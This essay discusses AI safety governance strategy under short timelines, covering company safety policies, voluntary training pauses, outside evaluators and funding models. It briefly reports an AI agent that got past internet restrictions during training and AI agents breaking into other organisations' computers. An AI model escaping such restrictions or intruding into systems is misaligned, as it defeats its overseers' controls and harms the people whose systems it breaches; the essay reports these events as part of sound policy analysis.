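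One strategist answered that this could easily make things worse, since public money would mostly speed up AGI. If he came to think a government would probably spend more than $1 billion in a year helping a company build AGI, he would put much more effort into national policy, mainly to prevent bad decisions. So short timelines can justify policy work even for someone who doesn't expect governments to pass any good laws.

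Another critic doubted that companies adopt expensive safeguards just because they are asked to. In the critic's view, companies do so when a powerful state makes the safeguards a condition of selling there, or threatens fines or prison. The critic made an exception for research companies that don't yet have to make a profit, but thought this might not last. Start-ups would be even harder to persuade because they have strong incentives to skip safeguards.

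Some work that seems not to need legislation also depends on governments. The strategists hoped to work through the small number of chip suppliers to build safety mechanisms into AI hardware. A reader pointed out that engineers would first have to develop the mechanisms and governments would have to require them. Even then, older chips without them would stay in use for years. Monitoring large training runs needs no new hardware, so it could start sooner.

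Advocates can also work with governments in many ways that are quicker than passing a law. An AI safety researcher later drew up a plan for very short timelines that relied on the companies, and a critic listed measures it had left out. Advocates could demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials, train people to explain the risks to them, help agencies prepare for an emergency, and work out what the trailing companies should do if one developer got far ahead. These measures could be useful within months, and they would make a good decision more likely if a government suddenly took an interest.

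So far the record supports the strategists' low expectations of American law on frontier safety. No American law requires developers to isolate a model during training, and the state laws passed by the end of 2026 mostly require disclosure. The strategists also guessed correctly that the European Union might be more ambitious. But the United States imposed chip export controls in October 2022 without years of public campaigning, so their model of slow democratic persuasion fits poorly when officials see a threat to national security and already have the powers they need.

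### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the best test of whether company commitments hold under competition. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They also say that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

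That influence on legislation is a strong reason to try to change what companies do, even for someone who cares mainly about law. Legislators find it easier to require something a company already does, because opponents can't easily call it impossible.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. This is close to what the strategists'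 critic had predicted.

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that originally let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting the regular public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

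Anthropic still commits to delaying "highly capable" models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against one careless competitor, the situation many people with short timelines fear most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

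The policy counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI research has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress and the acceleration looks likely to continue. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in November was 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR did not measure exactly what the policy defines, but Anthropic may be close to the threshold with little prospect of proving that its competitors are far behind.

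Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. One revision gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to demand outside review of risk reports. Another redefined the threshold for automated research. A company can correct a mistake in weeks when a legislature might take years, but it can also weaken a safeguard that quickly.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by outside experts and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compared this with the inspections that aircraft must pass before they fly. Advocates who persuade a company's leaders may therefore gain both changes inside the company and allies in lobbying for a law.

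### Pauses without a promise

A few months after Anthropic weakened its commitment, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had stopped the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

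No law required these pauses, so the critic was wrong if he meant that companies never make sacrifices voluntarily. But the pauses followed real break-ins, which exposed the companies to lawsuits, new legislation and embarrassment, so fear of governments may have contributed. They also interrupted only part of each company's work. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8% in two weeks. A pause long enough for a competitor to take the lead would be a far larger sacrifice, and the events of 2026 don't show that any company would make it.

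### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's staff began to receive that access at Anthropic about five weeks later, in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). California, by comparison, has until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for organisations that verify AI safety.

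NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

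OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. METR's first assessment covers one training run, although it is the largest of its kind at OpenAI to date. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of retreat.

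The two companies made similar promises on the same day but gave different levels of access. Each chooses its own evaluators, and NDTV, citing Reuters, reported that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. A law setting minimum terms for access and publication could remove some of these differences. Legislators drafting such a law now have two sets of terms to compare, so the voluntary programmes may save time even if the companies later abandon them.

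### How much a change in timelines matters

The most important objection to the strategists' whole method was that they advised people according to whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, although a reasonable forecast gives both some probability. A commenter argued that moving the median of such a forecast by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points. He thought high-variance gambles tend to look good only to people who are far too confident about the date.

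Whether a two-year change matters depends on how far away the median is. Suppose the natural logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. This is a wide forecast, with about a two in three chance that the wait is between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. If the median is *m* years away, the probability of arrival within five years is Φ(ln(5/*m*)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

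| Median moves from | Probability of arrival within five years |
|---|---|
| 20 years to 18 | 8% to 10% |
| 10 years to 8 | 24% to 32% |
| 6 years to 4 | 43% to 59% |

The commenter was right about the distant medians common in 2022. But for a forecaster in late 2026 whose median is about 2030, a two-year shift makes a large difference. Even so, the probability stays well short of certainty, so a plan that ignores the other possibility is still a serious gamble.

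The same forecast also weakens the case for giving up on legislation. If a new law takes four years from first draft to enforcement, it has about a 66% chance of taking effect before transformative AI arrives with a median of six years, and a 50% chance with a median of four. The delay reduces the expected value of the work by about a third in the first case and by half in the second. Legislation is still the better choice in both cases for someone who thinks work on companies is worth less than half as much as a law that arrives in time.

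One of the strategists largely accepted the point about distributions as it applies to a whole movement. He wanted funders to keep paying for work that would matter only under long timelines, such as building an AI safety community in China. But he thought optimising for every possible date would demand too much of one person or organisation, and suggested that each aim to solve its part of the problem by a particular year. He also thought funders were too cautious. In most fields, waiting two years to find better founders does little harm, and funders may carry that habit into a field where waiting does a lot of harm.

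### When each kind of work is most useful

Timelines also affect the order in which people should do things. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that one reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about the future, so research on a distant danger may address the wrong problem, or one that somebody else would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

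Other work is more useful the earlier it is done, such as correcting a movement's course or improving an organisation's skills or influence. Recruiting people early can multiply the work done later, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

Short timelines weaken both halves of this argument. Growth of 20% a year would turn one hour into about 95 over 25 years, close to Ord's figure, but into only about 2.5 over five years. Nearsightedness also matters less when the danger is close enough to examine. People can now study AI agents that have broken into other organisations' computers, which nobody could do in 2014. Someone with short timelines should therefore move from recruitment towards direct work, and recruit mainly people who can contribute soon. The two strategists agreed, favouring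 senior researchers and highly motivated young people over undergraduates with years of study ahead.

This shift doesn't depend entirely on short timelines. When Ord wrote, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He still recommended general preparation mainly for the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. On his original schedule, more direct work was due by 2024.

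Ord also noted that some work has "serial depth", meaning that its stages have to be done one after another, like building the floors of a skyscraper. He was unsure how far ahead such work has to start. Law is a clearer example than research, because a legislature can't pass a bill before someone drafts it, and an agency can't enforce a rule before writing it. Extra money shortens these stages only slightly. A government programme that might be useful in 2030 therefore has to start now or be abandoned, whereas a company evaluation that takes three months can wait until a suitable model exists.

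Poor foresight matters less when building up money, political influence and trusted advocates, because people can redirect them as they learn more. This is a reason to build general expertise in government before deciding on every rule. Ord made an exception for early research that reveals whether a risk is real or attracts other researchers, since it helps steer later work in the right direction.

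### Competing, cooperating or stopping

Short timelines also affect what advocates should want countries to do. Another group of AI governance researchers compared three strategies. Under cooperative development, several companies and countries continue to build AI while sharing safety standards and investing in defences against misuse. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build transformative AI first and keep control of it. Under a global moratorium, development stops at a certain level until researchers can show that going further is safe.

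The researchers judged each strategy by how soon transformative AI would arrive and how hard alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) would be. With more than 20 years, they generally preferred cooperation, because countries would have time to build trust and defences. With less than five years, they thought strategic advantage became more attractive if alignment was easy or moderately difficult. If alignment was very hard, they favoured a moratorium, because anybody's AI would be dangerous and winning the race would achieve nothing. They also favoured a moratorium if timelines were extremely short, even with easy alignment, because societies would have no time to prepare for misuse.

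Expecting transformative AI soon isn't enough to decide whether a country should speed up AI development or stop it. Two people who both expect it in 2029 can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks alignment is nearly solved and the other thinks it may be impossible.

Critics found the same weakness in this comparison as in the earlier advice about 2030, because it shows which strategy is best only if the timeline and the difficulty of alignment are already known. One commenter argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because losing control of AI would be so much worse than delaying its benefits. One of the researchers agreed that a calculation using full probability distributions would probably favour a moratorium more than theirs did. He added that a failed attempt at a moratorium could be worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers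 while others continued.

The main argument against a moratorium is that it would be hard to achieve, and the researchers ranked it the hardest of the three. A critic also claimed that stopping large training runs would gain only a year or two, since better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI on personal computers. Another commenter replied that it would probably take many years to get from the first multibillion-dollar superintelligence to one that ran on a few consumer chips. If so, controlling large data centres could still gain valuable time.

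Pursuing strategic advantage has a different problem. A government that invests heavily in winning the race because it expects short timelines can make them shorter, both by speeding up AI itself and by giving its rivals a reason to do the same. If transformative AI would otherwise have been 15 years away, the government would have lost much of the time needed for cooperation. The researchers suggested cooperative development as the default under uncertainty, where circumstances allow, because it is easier to abandon if it fails. A moratorium that takes effect only when tests show a specified danger would also preserve some of this flexibility.

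### Dividing effort between projects

A simple example shows how probability should affect the choice between projects. Suppose that project A places more evaluators inside AI companies and project B trains specialists for government over many years. Project A is worth 10 units if timelines are short and 4 if they are long. Project B is worth 3 and 12. These values are invented. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the expected values are:

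A: 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*

B: 3*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 9*p*

A is better only when 15*p* > 8, so *p* must exceed about 53%. In the earlier forecast, a median of six years gave a 43% chance of arrival within five years, which favours B, while a median of four years gave 59%, which favours A. Someone who expects transformative AI in about six years could therefore still do better to choose B, the slow project.

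High-variance gambles that can do damage are worth taking only at an even higher probability of short timelines. Suppose a rushed version of A would discredit its supporters, making it worth −4 instead of 4 under long timelines. It would then beat B only if the probability of short timelines exceeded about 70%.

So far the example assumes that all the money goes to one project and that its value doesn't depend on how much others have already spent. In practice, the first few evaluators at a company will probably discover more than the next few, and a government will hire the most suitable specialists first. Suppose that results grow with the square root of spending, so that doubling a project's budget raises its results by about 41%. If *a* and *b* are the expected values of A and B, and a share *x* of the budget goes to A, the total is *a*√*x* + *b*√(1 − *x*). The best share for A is the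 point at which moving another dollar in either direction gains nothing:

*x* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

| Probability of short timelines | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Best share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 | 10.2 | 21% |
| 40% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 37% |
| 60% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 57% |
| 80% | 8.8 | 4.8 | 77% |

A funder who has to choose one project should switch completely when the probability passes 53%. If returns diminish, raising the probability from 40% to 60% moves only a fifth of the budget. At 50%, the best mix produces about 37% more than spending everything on B.

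A mix also limits the damage from overconfidence. A funder might put the probability of short timelines at 90% when the evidence supports only 40%. Using the formula, the funder would give 85% of the budget to A and achieve about 86% of the best possible result. Spending everything on A would achieve only 61%.

This reasoning applies more to a large funder than to one person. Someone who divides a career between evaluating models and drafting legislation may never become good at either, because both take years to learn. One person also adds too little to a large field to reduce the returns on further work there, so the field loses nothing if that person specialises.

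The right specialism depends on what others are already doing as well as on the timeline. Suppose the probability of short timelines is 60%, which makes the best share for project A 57%, but 80% of the field already works on A. By the same formula, the next person would do about 1.7 times as much good by joining B as by joining A. Someone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive within five years could therefore be right to spend those years training government specialists, if most people who share that belief already work on the companies.
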